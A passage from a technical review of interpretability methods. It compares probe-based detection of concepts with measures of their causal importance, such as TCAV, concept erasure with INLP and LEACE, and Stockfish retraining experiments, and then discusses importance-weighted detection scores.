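| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Top 16 by alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Top 16 by gradient | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use the direction that the probe reads, and the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. The features with the largest gradients drove behaviour no better than the probe's own top features, so the 12% overlap does not measure the overlap between what the probe reads and what drives behaviour. Combining the probe's weights with how strongly each feature fires nearly tripled the flip rate.

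The difference between features high in both rankings and features high only for the probe was also smaller in a stricter test, which ranked features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the first set flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing the second flipped 8.5%. The main experiment covers one model and one layer, and other concepts may behave differently. It does show that a probe can score high at detecting truth even when much of what it reads has little effect on the answer.

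### What decodability is still good for

Strong, easily decoded features often do matter. Lampinen and colleagues stress that the easy feature in their experiment had a causal role, and that networks with similar representations of it looked similar because they shared part of their computation. They object to treating the most visible features as the only ones.

Decodability also indicates what a network could learn to do with little further training. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues correct networks like the coat-and-dress one by keeping all the earlier layers and retraining only the last one, on a small set of images without the misleading correlation. For a classifier, this amounts to training a linear probe for the task and using it as the new output layer, so the probe's accuracy measures how well the adapted network would do.

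Kirichenko and colleagues found the same potential in classifiers of land birds and water birds. A network trained only on images whose background matched the bird had 38.4% accuracy in the worst group on a test set that included mismatched backgrounds. The same network reached 94% when the background was plain grey. These networks had first trained on ImageNet, and may have learned many of their bird features there. Ravichander and colleagues allow for the same possibility in language. The contents of a network's representations matter to someone who plans to reuse them, whatever their source.

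Strength also matters for adaptation. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their small networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the new classifiers relied much more on the easy one. Two networks could therefore have equal detection scores for a concept but differ in how readily a new classifier would rely on it.

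## Measuring a concept's importance in behaviour

A concept is important to a network's behaviour if changing the concept, and nothing else, changes what the network does. For a yes/no concept c and an output f, the size of the change is

effect = average of f when an experimenter sets c to 1 − average of f when the experimenter sets c to 0.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews the causal concept effect and several other measures. The causal concept effect is the most direct, but few concepts can be changed without changing others. Researchers therefore use substitutes that intervene on the activations or the training data, or that do not intervene at all. These substitutes can rank the same two concepts differently by importance.

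Network B from the previous section is a useful test case because the right answer is known. Its hidden units are h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent inputs, and its output is h₁ − h₂ = x₁. A linear probe recovers x₂ perfectly from the hidden units, but the importance of x₂ is 0 because changing x₂ in the input never changes the output.

### Sensitivity along a concept direction

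The best-known measure is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). It starts with a concept activation vector v, meaning the weights of a linear classifier for a concept such as stripes. For each zebra photograph, with activations z, the next step is to compute the sensitivity

S = ∇f(z) · v,

which is the rate at which the network's zebra score f rises as the activations move along v. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with S > 0. A score near 1 means that stripes nearly always push the network towards "zebra", and a score near 0.5 means that they have no consistent effect. Researchers also compare the score with those of directions trained on random examples.

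The TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so it ignores the size of the effect. Suppose one concept has a sensitivity of 0.001 in all 100 photographs, while another has a sensitivity of 5 in 60 of them and −0.01 in the other 40. The first gets a TCAV score of 1 and the second only 0.6. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for estimating the effects of concepts on language models, uses the raw sensitivities instead, an option TCAV's inventors had allowed.

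Signs are also unstable for concepts with little influence. More training examples make the direction v more precise, but if the true sensitivity is close to zero, tiny errors in v can still flip the estimated sign. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with the average of Φ(αS). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at S = 0, and α sets how steeply it rises. One choice of α turns the score into the probability that the concept's true influence is positive. This fixes the instability, but a tiny effect can still score close to 1 if there is enough data to be sure of its sign.

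A more basic problem is that the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. In network B, the gradient of the output is (1, −1) everywhere. The best probe for x₂ uses only h₂, so its direction is (0, 1) and S is −1 for every input. Under TCAV, this would mean that x₂ consistently lowers the output. But raising x₂ in the input raises both hidden units equally, so the activations move along (1, 1). The sensitivity in that direction is 0, which is correct because x₂ has no effect on the output.

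This second kind of direction is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) compared the two kinds on artificial bird images, where the true influence of each body part was known. Mean-difference directions gave the right sign, but classifier weights could make the wing appear to count against a class it supported. The paper concludes that the usual classifier-based directions can give arbitrary TCAV scores.

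Correlated concepts are a problem for both kinds of direction. Yeh and colleagues imagine a network that responds only to an animal's colour, tested on data where 90% of cats are white and 90% of dogs are black. The directions for "cat" and "white" will be similar, so the network may appear to rely on "cat" when tested with TCAV. The result can also depend on the layer, since *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that directions for the same concept in different layers can have different effects.

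### Attribution over concepts

A gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. Suppose a class score is min(s, 1), where s is the strength of a concept in the activations. At s = 3 the gradient is 0, although removing the concept would lower the score from 1 to 0.

Concept integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the gradient along a path from a baseline b to the actual activations z. If v has length 1 and b is z without its component along v, then

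attribution = (z − b) · v × ∫₀¹ v · ∇f(b + t(z − b)) dt.

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the attribution is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Because the path runs straight along v, the result always equals f(z) − f(b), the change in the output from removing the component along v. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) similarly measures the effect of a finite step along v, to capture effects that the gradient misses.

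The main weakness is the choice of baseline. If s is never below 2 in real inputs, a baseline of 0 tests the network on activations it never produces. A baseline of 2 is more realistic but would make the attribution 0.

Integrated gradients score one direction at a time. Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, instead divide credit among all the concepts on a list. Let η(S) be the completeness of a set of concepts S, meaning how well the network's later layers can do their job when they receive only those concepts. With m concepts on the list, concept i gets

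φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the average amount that concept i adds to completeness over all the orders in which the concepts could join the list. If either of two concepts is sufficient alone, whichever comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets 0.5. The values for all the concepts add up to the completeness of the full list.

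With 172 concepts there are about 6 × 10⁵¹ sets, so researchers can only sample them. A more serious problem is that completeness depends on the information in a concept, even if the network doesn't use that information. An unused concept that always occurs together with a used one would also get a value of 0.5.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

Researchers can measure a concept's importance by erasing it from a layer, letting the rest of the network run, and seeing how much worse the network performs. *Amnesic Probing* did this for six grammatical and semantic properties in BERT, including parts of speech and the type of grammatical link between words. The task was to predict words from BERT's activations.

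To erase a property, the experiment used iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear probe with weights w and removes the component of the activations along w:

z′ = z − (w · z / ‖w‖²) w.

It then trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. (With more than two labels, each round removes several directions.)

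Performance could fall simply because the activations were damaged, so the experiment had two controls. One removed an equal number of random directions. The other gave the network the correct labels of the erased property and retrained the output step, to see whether this restored performance.

BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before anything was erased. Erasing named-entity labels, which mark words as names of people, places and so on, lowered this to 83%, compared with 93% for the random control. Erasing the labels for the start and end of phrases did not lower accuracy, although probes could predict both with over 83% accuracy. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, erasing these two labels lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points, so a property's importance also depends on the task.

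The paper's finding that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with importance is less certain than it sounds. It relies on raw accuracies, which are hard to compare across properties because the most common label accounts for 86% of words for named entities but only 11% for grammatical links. The rank correlation between accuracy and the loss from erasure is about −0.09 with raw accuracy and 0.6 with chance-corrected accuracy. Neither figure is reliable with only six properties, so the data doesn't show that detection and importance are unrelated.

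INLP is also a crude way of erasing. For grammatical links it removed 738 directions, and BERT's activations have only 768. Network B shows how such damage arises:

| Method of erasing x₂ | Remaining activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁ + x₂, x₂) | x₁ |
| INLP, after one round | (x₁ + x₂, 0) | x₁ + x₂ |
| INLP, after two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Mean projection | (x₁/2, −x₁/2) | x₁ |
| LEACE | (x₁, 0) | x₁ |

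INLP first removes h₂. A probe can still partly predict x₂ from x₁ + x₂, so the next round removes h₁ too. This destroys the output, which makes x₂ look essential. Mean projection removes the direction along which the average activations change with the concept, here (1, 1). This leaves the output intact.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest average change that prevents any linear probe from beating a constant guess. For a single concept it computes

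z′ = z − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the average of the activations, Σ is their covariance matrix, and δ is the covariance of each activation with the concept. This also gives the right answer for network B.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table shows the accuracy of word prediction after erasure, starting from 94.1%:

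| Erased property | INLP | As many random directions as INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical links | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

For the first two properties, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results are no evidence that BERT uses those properties. Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions, and removing that many at random reduced performance by less than half a point. The importance ranking also depends on the method. Grammatical links rank first under INLP, but detailed parts of speech rank first under the other two methods.

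### Collateral damage

Even a precise method can erase too much if it is aimed at the wrong features. Pálsson and Björnsson cite Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), who found that removal guided by a probe can fail to remove the concept while destroying other features that the task needs. This happens because the probe is likely to rely on features other than the concept. Klein gives the example of a probe with the score T + 0.5 × N, where T is the target and N is a nuisance. If a network stores T and N in two separate units, erasing the probe's direction leaves only the combination 0.5 × T − N, which keeps some of the target and loses some of the nuisance.

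Linear erasure also removes whatever correlates with the concept, even when the method is precise. If x₁ and x₂ in network B have a correlation of 0.8, erasing x₂ with LEACE changes the output to x₁ − 0.8x₂, although the network never used x₂. The control that restores the erased labels would not detect this mistake, because a retrained output step that is given x₂ can add 0.8x₂ back and recover x₁ exactly.

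Mueller and colleagues measured side effects by strengthening concepts instead of erasing them. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and found the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that best matched each value, such as "past tense". They then set that feature to five times its highest normal activation and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the effect on every concept. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. Average scores were between 0.25 and 0.84 across two language models and three SAE designs, so the side effects usually added up to more than the intended effect.

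Tests without intervention did not reveal these side effects, because most features seemed to respond to only one concept. The side effects didn't come from interactions between features, since changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Such strong steering may push activations far outside their normal range, so erasure could have smaller side effects. But the result shows that a feature that detects only one concept can still influence several, and an importance score based on overall performance would attribute all of that influence to the concept it detects.

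### Withholding a concept from Stockfish's training

Pálsson and Björnsson avoided these problems by changing the training data instead of the activations. They studied the evaluation network of Stockfish 15.1, which estimates how good a position is while the engine searches ahead. They trained one regular network on the full data and six restricted ones, each on data that excluded every position where a particular concept was true. Each exclusion removed less than 14% of the data.

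Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one, 3,000 at each of three search depths (14, 15 and 16). The concept's importance is the loss of playing strength in Elo points, the standard rating scale in chess. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) of the available points, or about 45.5% for D = 31.6.

| Withheld concept | When it is true | Win rate | Elo drop |
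|---|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | Only one side has a queen | 45.5% | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Bishop pair advantage | Only one side has two bishops | 46.9% | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Rook pair advantage | Only one side has two rooks | 48.3% | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Knight pair advantage | Only one side has two knights | 48.6% | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 49.0% | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
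| Five dark-square pawns | Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 49.7% | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Pálsson and Björnsson included the last concept because they expected it to be irrelevant, and its drop is not statistically significant. The difference between rooks and knights is not significant either. The order otherwise agrees with chess books, particularly on the high value of the bishop pair.

To check that the restricted networks hadn't just become worse overall, they estimated how much each one valued the pieces. They did this by fitting each network's evaluations with a weighted sum of the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The network trained without queen advantages valued a queen at about half a pawn less than the regular network did. The one trained without bishop pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without knight pair advantages overvalued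 the second knight. For most concepts, the change in behaviour matched the missing concept.

They also trained three kinds of probe on the second layer of each network, using one million positions from human games. In the regular network, probe accuracy was nearly the same for the bishop pair and the knight pair. Withholding the bishop pair lowered the Elo rating by about twice as much, a difference that probe accuracy alone would not show.

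Across all six concepts, probe accuracy correlated moderately with importance (0.69 for linear probes, 0.68 for decision trees and 0.73 for neural probes). *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024), the thesis that includes this work, describes the relationship in the same way. The drop in accuracy when the network was trained without the concept correlated more strongly with importance (0.83, 0.87 and 0.92, respectively). Accuracy fell noticeably for the queen and bishop pair advantages and stayed about the same for the less important concepts.

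Six concepts are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.73 runs from about −0.2 to 0.97, and for 0.92 it runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. Pálsson and Björnsson also tried to predict each concept's Elo drop from the other five. Predictions from probe accuracy were off by 8.8 to 9.8 points on average, hardly better than the 10.2 points from guessing the average of the other five drops. Predictions from the drop in accuracy were off by 3.7 to 5.8 points, but they save little work because they require the same retrained networks as the Elo measurement itself.

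Retraining has weaknesses as a measure of importance too. Positions with a queen advantage differ from others in many ways, so the restricted network misses more than the concept itself. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that removing correlated concepts may have caused some of the harm. The method also measures how useful it was to learn from these positions, which isn't quite the same as how much the finished network relies on the concept. A network can partly make up for the missing positions, since it still learns what a bishop is worth from other games. Retraining also takes too much compute for most large models.

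### Concept changes in the preferred moves

A chess network's move choices also provide evidence about which concepts it favours. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* studied a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero that gives every legal move m a probability π(m). Let c(s) be the value of a concept in the current position s and c(s′) its value after the move. The network's preference for the concept is

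Δc = Σ_m π(m) × [c(s′) − c(s)],

the expected change in the concept if the network picked its move at random according to these probabilities. The concepts came from Stockfish's evaluation terms, in hundredths of a pawn.

Suppose the network assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three legal moves, which change the threats against the opponent by +20, −10 and +50. The preference is 12 − 3 + 5 = +14. Choosing among the three moves with equal probability would give +20, so the network creates fewer threats than chance even though its preference is positive.

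The paper avoids this problem by comparing different layers on the same positions. To find the moves an intermediate layer would rank highest, it switched off the contributions of all later layers and applied the network's normal output step. Early and middle layers put more weight on attacking concepts, while late layers put more on the safety of the network's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats. In many chess puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move, often a sacrifice, but the final output replaced it with a quieter one.

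This pattern alone doesn't prove that safety caused the change, because one move affects many concepts. Castling, for example, protects the king but also brings a rook into play. The researchers therefore changed the activations at each layer in the direction that would most alter a given preference. Reducing the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13 raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same change also solved 71.7% of a separate set of puzzles that an earlier layer had solved but the final output got wrong. Changing the activations in random directions had much smaller effects.

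The measure has the advantage of needing no probe, because it reads the concepts from the board. For the same reason, it can't show that the network represents them. It also covers only one move ahead, so it leaves out the opponent's reply and everything after it, such as a checkmate that a sacrifice makes possible. Comparing the sizes of different preferences is risky, because Stockfish's programmers decided how many hundredths of a pawn each concept is worth.

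### Estimating correlated concepts together

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) deals with correlation by scoring all the concepts together. It divides the variance of a layer's activations among the listed concepts, the outcome the network is meant to predict, and an unexplained remainder. The shares add up to 1.

The method has three steps:

1. Scale every concept and every activation to the same variance.
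2. Find the mixture of concepts and the mixture of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract both from the data and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% to the relationship between concepts and activations.
3. Divide the variance explained by each pair among the original concepts. The concept with the largest weight in the mixture comes first and gets everything it can explain. Each later concept gets only what it adds.

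The last step matters when concepts overlap. Suppose two concepts have a correlation of 0.8. One alone explains 60% of the variance of a mixture of activations, the other alone explains 57%, and together they explain 65%. There are several ways to divide the 65%:

| Rule | Stronger concept | Weaker concept |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 60% | 57% |
| Only what each adds to the other | 8% | 5% |
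| Shapley average over both orders | 34% | 31% |
| ICON | 60% | 5% |

ICON's rule is suited to finding the one concept behind a suspicious result, because it gives little credit to concepts that are merely correlated. But when two concepts are this close, a slightly different sample could reverse their order and give nearly all the credit to the other one.

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on skin cancer classifiers. They added a picture of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images used for training. As this share rose, the importance ICON assigned to the lens at the network's output increased from about 0% to 43%. They then tested the network trained without lens images on data where lenses and melanoma had a correlation of up to 0.94. ICON correctly assigned the lens less than 1%, while the share based on linear probes rose to as much as 12%.

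In another test, a network identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data where sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, which supports ICON's result.

ICON doesn't intervene on the network, though, and a concept's share of the variance inside a layer can differ from its effect on behaviour. Scaling the activations keeps units with unusually large values from distorting the shares, but a concept copied into many units that the next layer doesn't use would still get a large share. In simulations with 90 small networks, ICON estimated the concepts' shares in two hidden layers more accurately than seven other methods, but the true values in that test were also shares of variance. At the final output, where variance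 does describe behaviour, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON. ICON also assumes that the layer represents concepts linearly, so it counts variance from concepts represented nonlinearly as unexplained.

### Redundancy

A concept can also look unimportant because the network has more than one copy of it. Suppose two units, h₁ and h₂, are each 1 when the king is in check and 0 otherwise, and the output is max(h₁, h₂). Erasing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so testing them one at a time gives each an importance of 0. Erasing both removes the network's response to check.

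Some redundancy of this kind seems likely in real networks. Mueller and colleagues found that probes generally needed about 10 SAE features to predict a concept as well as possible, so removing the best feature would leave much of the information in place. This doesn't prove that the network uses the others, but a test that removes only one feature can't rule it out.

A network can also hold copies of a concept in a different format or layer. Pálsson and Björnsson note that in the BERT experiments, later layers could recover some of what INLP had erased, because INLP removes only linearly readable information. Skip connections could also carry a concept past a layer where an experimenter erased it.

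Two different concepts can also be redundant. A chess network might recognise danger to its king either from the attacking pieces nearby or from the missing pawns in front of it. If the two usually occur together, erasing one may barely affect the network's play because it can still use the other. Measures that credit each concept only with what it adds to the rest have the same problem, and Rane and colleagues warn that such measures can give an important concept a score near zero.

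An experimenter can check for redundancy by erasing the concepts separately and then together. If erasing the attackers lowers the network's rating by 2 Elo points, erasing the missing pawns lowers it by 3, and erasing both lowers it by 30, then 25 points of the loss appear only when both are gone. An experimenter can check a single concept for redundancy by erasing it at every layer and confirming that new probes, including nonlinear ones, can no longer detect it. Removing more information also increases the risk of damaging other information the network uses, so each test needs a control that removes the same number of random directions.

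## Weighting detection scores by importance

An importance-weighted score averages detection scores so that a concept that decides many moves counts for more than one that decides few. If s_c is the detection score of concept c and w_c is its importance, the weighted score is

R_w = Σ w_c s_c / Σ w_c.

With equal weights, the weighted mean of the detection scores is their plain mean. The scores should be chance-corrected, and the weights should be zero or positive. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the weights can be in any unit, such as Elo points or percentage points of lost accuracy.

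### When weights change a ranking

Let s̄ be the plain mean of the C detection scores and w̄ the mean weight. The covariance of weights and scores is

Cov(w, s) = (1 / C) × Σ (w_c − w̄)(s_c − s̄) = (1 / C) × Σ w_c s_c − w̄ s̄.

Solving for Σ w_c s_c and dividing by Σ w_c = C × w̄ gives

R_w = s̄ + Cov(w, s) / w̄.

Weighting raises a network's score if its more important concepts tend to be easier to detect, and lowers it if they tend to be harder to detect. If weights and scores are uncorrelated, weighting doesn't change the score, however unequal the weights are.

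To compare two networks using the same weights, let d_c be the first network's score on concept c minus the second's. The weighted gap between them is

D_w = d̄ + Cov(w, d) / w̄.

If the first network has the higher plain mean, the ranking reverses when Cov(w, d) / w̄ is below −d̄. This requires the second network to be better on concepts with large weights. It can't happen if the first network is at least as good on every concept. It also can't happen if the first network's lead is large enough, because a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations. Weighting can therefore change the gap by at most

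σ_d × (σ_w / w̄),

where σ_d and σ_w are the standard deviations of the differences and the weights.

These guarantees no longer hold if each network has its own weights. Suppose network A scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two concepts, and network B scores 0.8 and 0.4. If A uses only the second concept and B uses only the first, their weighted scores are 0.5 and 0.8, although A scores higher on both concepts.

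### An example with two reversals

Here are invented scores and importances for two new chess networks, A and B:

| | Bishop pair | Open file | Pin | Mate threat | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection score in A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Detection score in B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Importance in A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| Importance in B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |

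A has the higher plain mean. B's play depends mostly on mate threats, which probes can barely read from A. The weighted scores are:

| Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |
| B's importances for both | 0.43 | 0.74 | B |
| A's importances for both | 0.76 | 0.54 | A |
| Average of A's and B's importances for both | 0.595 | 0.64 | B |
| Each network's own importances | 0.76 | 0.74 | A |

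Scoring both networks with B's weights reverses the ranking, and scoring A with its own weights instead restores it. The covariance formula explains the first reversal. With B's weights, Cov(w, s) / w̄ is −0.22 for A and +0.14 for B, so the gap moves by 0.36 in B's favour, which is almost the largest change these weights could produce.

### Choosing the weights

Scoring both networks with the same importance weights measures how well each represents the concepts that matter by a single standard, so any difference in score comes from their representations. But B's weights favour a network that represents the concepts B uses well. Averaging the two sets of weights is fairer, though it still gives a concept little weight if neither network has learned to use it.

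Weighting a network's detection scores by how much that network uses each concept measures how well it represents the concepts it uses. This can be useful for studying one network. For example, a low weighted average would suggest that a linear probe misses much of what drives the network's behaviour. But these weights are a poor basis for comparing richness between networks. A network can hardly base its behaviour on a concept it doesn't represent, so the concepts it represents worst tend to get low weights and barely affect the average.

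In the example, A's own-weighted score is 0.76. If A stopped using mate threats, its score would rise to 0.74 / 0.9 = 0.82. If A instead learned more about them, so that their detection score rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and their importance from 0.1 to 0.3, its weighted score would fall to 0.89 / 1.2 = 0.74. In general, the score changes with w_c at a rate of (s_c − R_w) / Σ w_c, so using a concept more lowers the score whenever its detection score is below the weighted average.

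Leaving out the division avoids this problem. The total Σ w_c s_c would fall from 0.76 to 0.74 if A stopped using mate threats and rise to 0.89 if it learned more about them. But the totals of two networks are comparable only if their importances are in the same unit. Elo points could work for chess networks, but gradients usually would not, because their size depends on how each network scales its output.

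With task-based weights, the score measures how well each network represents the concepts that matter for doing the task well. In chess, the weights could come from a strong reference player. They would then be independent of the networks being compared, but they would reflect how that player uses concepts, and another strong player might use them differently. Human experts could also set the weights, and the score would then measure richness by human standards.

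Weights can also come from a regression across many networks. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) uses a regression on *probing* accuracies to predict how well language models will do on a task after further training on it. The regression coefficients act as weights, though they show which probe results predict success across models, not which concepts any one model uses. When two concepts' scores rise and fall together across models, the regression can't reliably separate their effects and may give one of them a negative coefficient.

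Detection scores themselves are no substitute for importance, as Rane and colleagues warn. Putting w_c = s_c into the formula shows what would happen:

R_w = s̄ + Var(s) / s̄.

Var(s) is the variance of the scores, so this gives a bonus to networks with uneven scores and adds no information about use. A would score 0.76 and B 0.65.

The method of measuring importance also affects the weights. In the BERT experiment that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated, three grammatical properties could be weighted in proportion to the accuracy lost when each is erased. Erasing them with iterative nullspace projection would give weights of 46%, 43% and 11%. Erasing them with LEACE, a more precise method, would give 21%, 67% and 11%. The second and third properties also overlap, because they are detailed and broad part-of-speech categories. Two concepts that interfere, in Pont and Garth's sense, can both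 get weight for the same loss.

### How many concepts carry the weight

A long list can have most of its weight on a few concepts. Pálsson and Björnsson's six Elo drops, which they measured by withholding each concept from Stockfish's training data, add up to 83.5 points. Dividing each drop by this total gives its share:

| Concept | Elo drop | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|
| Queen advantage | 31.6 | 37.8% |
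| Bishop pair advantage | 21.7 | 26.0% |
| Rook pair advantage | 11.7 | 14.0% |
| Knight pair advantage | 10.0 | 12.0% |
| Opposite-coloured bishops | 6.7 | 8.0% |
| Five dark-square pawns | 1.8 | 2.2% |

If p_c is the share of concept c, the effective number of concepts is

n_eff = 1 / Σ p_c².

If k concepts have equal weight and the rest have none, n_eff is k. The squared Elo shares add up to 0.252, so n_eff is 3.97. The weights of the six concepts are therefore about as concentrated as four equal weights. In the invented example, which has four concepts, n_eff is 3.3 for A's weights and 2.4 for B's.

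The effective number also shows how much the weights can change a comparison, since

σ_w / w̄ = √(C / n_eff − 1).

For the Elo weights this is 0.71. If the differences between two networks' scores on these concepts had a standard deviation of 0.10, weighting could change the gap between the networks' mean scores by at most 0.071, so the weights could not reverse a larger lead in the plain mean.

The shares describe only the six listed concepts, not Stockfish's knowledge as a whole. Pálsson and Björnsson avoided concepts that are true in a large fraction of positions, because withholding those positions would have shrunk the training set too much. Such concepts could be more important than any of the six. Redundant concepts could matter more together than their separate Elo drops indicate. A concept that rarely occurs may have a small Elo drop even if it decides the game whenever it does occur.

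### Similarity and importance in image networks

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) provide the best evidence on how representation and importance combine in real networks, in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. They compared image classifiers without using a list of concepts chosen by people. For each class of image, such as "barbell", they cut 100 images into patches, ran the patches through a network, and used matrix factorisation to write the activations as combinations of 10 patterns. Each pattern is a concept, and its coefficient shows how strongly it is present in a patch.

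They then trained a linear model on a second network's activations to predict these coefficients. The similarity is the correlation between the predicted and real coefficients on images from the validation or test set. This is in effect a detection score, except that its labels come from the first network instead of people. It measures how well the second network represents a concept found in the first. They used concept integrated gradients to measure how important each concept was to the first network.

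They compared the layer before the output in four pairs of networks. The first three pairs classify ImageNet photographs, and the fourth classifies birds:

| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 70.6% and 79.8% |
| ViT-S and ViT-L | 81.3% and 85.8% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | 79.8% and 81.3% |
| DINO and MAE | about 71% each |

Most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. ResNets, which are convolutional networks, also had many concepts with low similarity and low importance. A plain mean would count these concepts in full, while a mean weighted by importance would mostly ignore them. In every pair except DINO and MAE, several concepts with low or medium similarity had medium or high importance. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that concepts of medium similarity and medium importance account for most of the differences between networks, but that some networks also have important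 concepts of their own.

One of these came from ResNet-50, which had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. The linear model trained on ViT-S's activations responded too strongly to weight plates and gym equipment, and too weakly to people. ViT-S had a concept for mixed fruit including strawberries that ResNet-50 seemed to lack. The two networks have nearly the same accuracy, so missing a concept does not necessarily make a network perform worse. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that several good strategies can exist for recognising the same class.

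To check the method on a known difference, they trained two ResNet-18s from scratch on bird photographs, some with a small pink square added at a random position. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, a kind of duck, so it helped identify them. For the other, it appeared on half the pictures of every class, so it didn't help identify any of them. Both networks reached about 34% accuracy. The first network's pink-square concept had almost zero similarity to anything in the second network. Two other concepts, the eider's black and white pattern and a water background, had high similarity.

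So the second network had apparently learned to discard the square, or at least to make it unreadable to this linear model, but Ravichander and colleagues' language networks kept most of the information about verb tense that their task didn't need. The pink square appeared at random during training and could have distracted the network, whereas the tense in the language networks' main experiment never varied. The pink-square test shows that the method can find a concept that one network uses and the other doesn't represent, but it doesn't show what happens when both networks represent a concept and only one uses it.

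Kondapaneni and colleagues then tested how similarity and importance relate to the first network's behaviour. For one concept at a time, they replaced the first network's coefficients with those predicted from the second network. They rebuilt the activations, ran them through the first network's output layer and compared the results with a baseline that used coefficients predicted from the first network's own activations. The rebuilt activations moved further from the baseline as similarity fell. The output probabilities also changed more as similarity fell if the concept was important, but poor similarity had no visible effect on them if it was unimportant.

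This supports weighting by importance, since a badly matched concept affected the output only if it was important. But the result partly follows from how importance is measured. Concept integrated gradients measure how the same output layer responds to the same coefficients, so replacing a concept with low importance should have little effect. A test that measured importance by retraining or a different kind of intervention would provide stronger evidence.

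In the baseline where Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted a network's concepts from its own activations, more important concepts tended to be easier to predict in ResNets, but important concepts could be hard to predict in some ViTs. Weighting each network's scores by its own concept importances would therefore tend to raise the overall score of ResNets, because their weights and scores covary positively, and might raise that of some ViTs less.

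An average similarity would also depend on the settings. Going from 10 to 20 concepts per class added a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones. Changing the random seed lowered the average less than changing the original training method. Two DINO networks that differed only in the seed for their training on birds had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for DINO and MAE with either seed.

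Another experiment shows that networks with similar concepts can differ greatly in accuracy. A ResNet-18 was trained without 169 classes of waterbirds, and then its last layer alone was retrained on all the birds. It reached 25% accuracy, compared with 34% for a network trained on all the birds throughout. Yet it had only slightly more dissimilar concepts than a network that differed from the fully trained one only in its random seed.

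Kondapaneni and colleagues plot similarity against importance instead of combining them in a weighted average. The plot shows which important concepts are poorly matched, which an average would hide. Comparing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 this way took almost 20 hours on one graphics card, including 11.5 hours to compute the importances.

### Published scores that use importance

No study seems to have ranked networks by an importance-weighted detection score. The closest precedent, *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018), instead weights a score for disentanglement, which is how far each unit of a representation captures only one property of the input. The paper used computer-generated pictures of a teapot that varied in five properties: horizontal angle, vertical angle, and the amounts of red, green and blue.

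They trained a regression model to predict each property from a network's 10 units. Let R_ij be the importance of unit i for predicting property j, and P_ij = R_ij / Σ_j R_ij be the share of the unit's importance that goes to property j. With K properties, the unit's score is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij.

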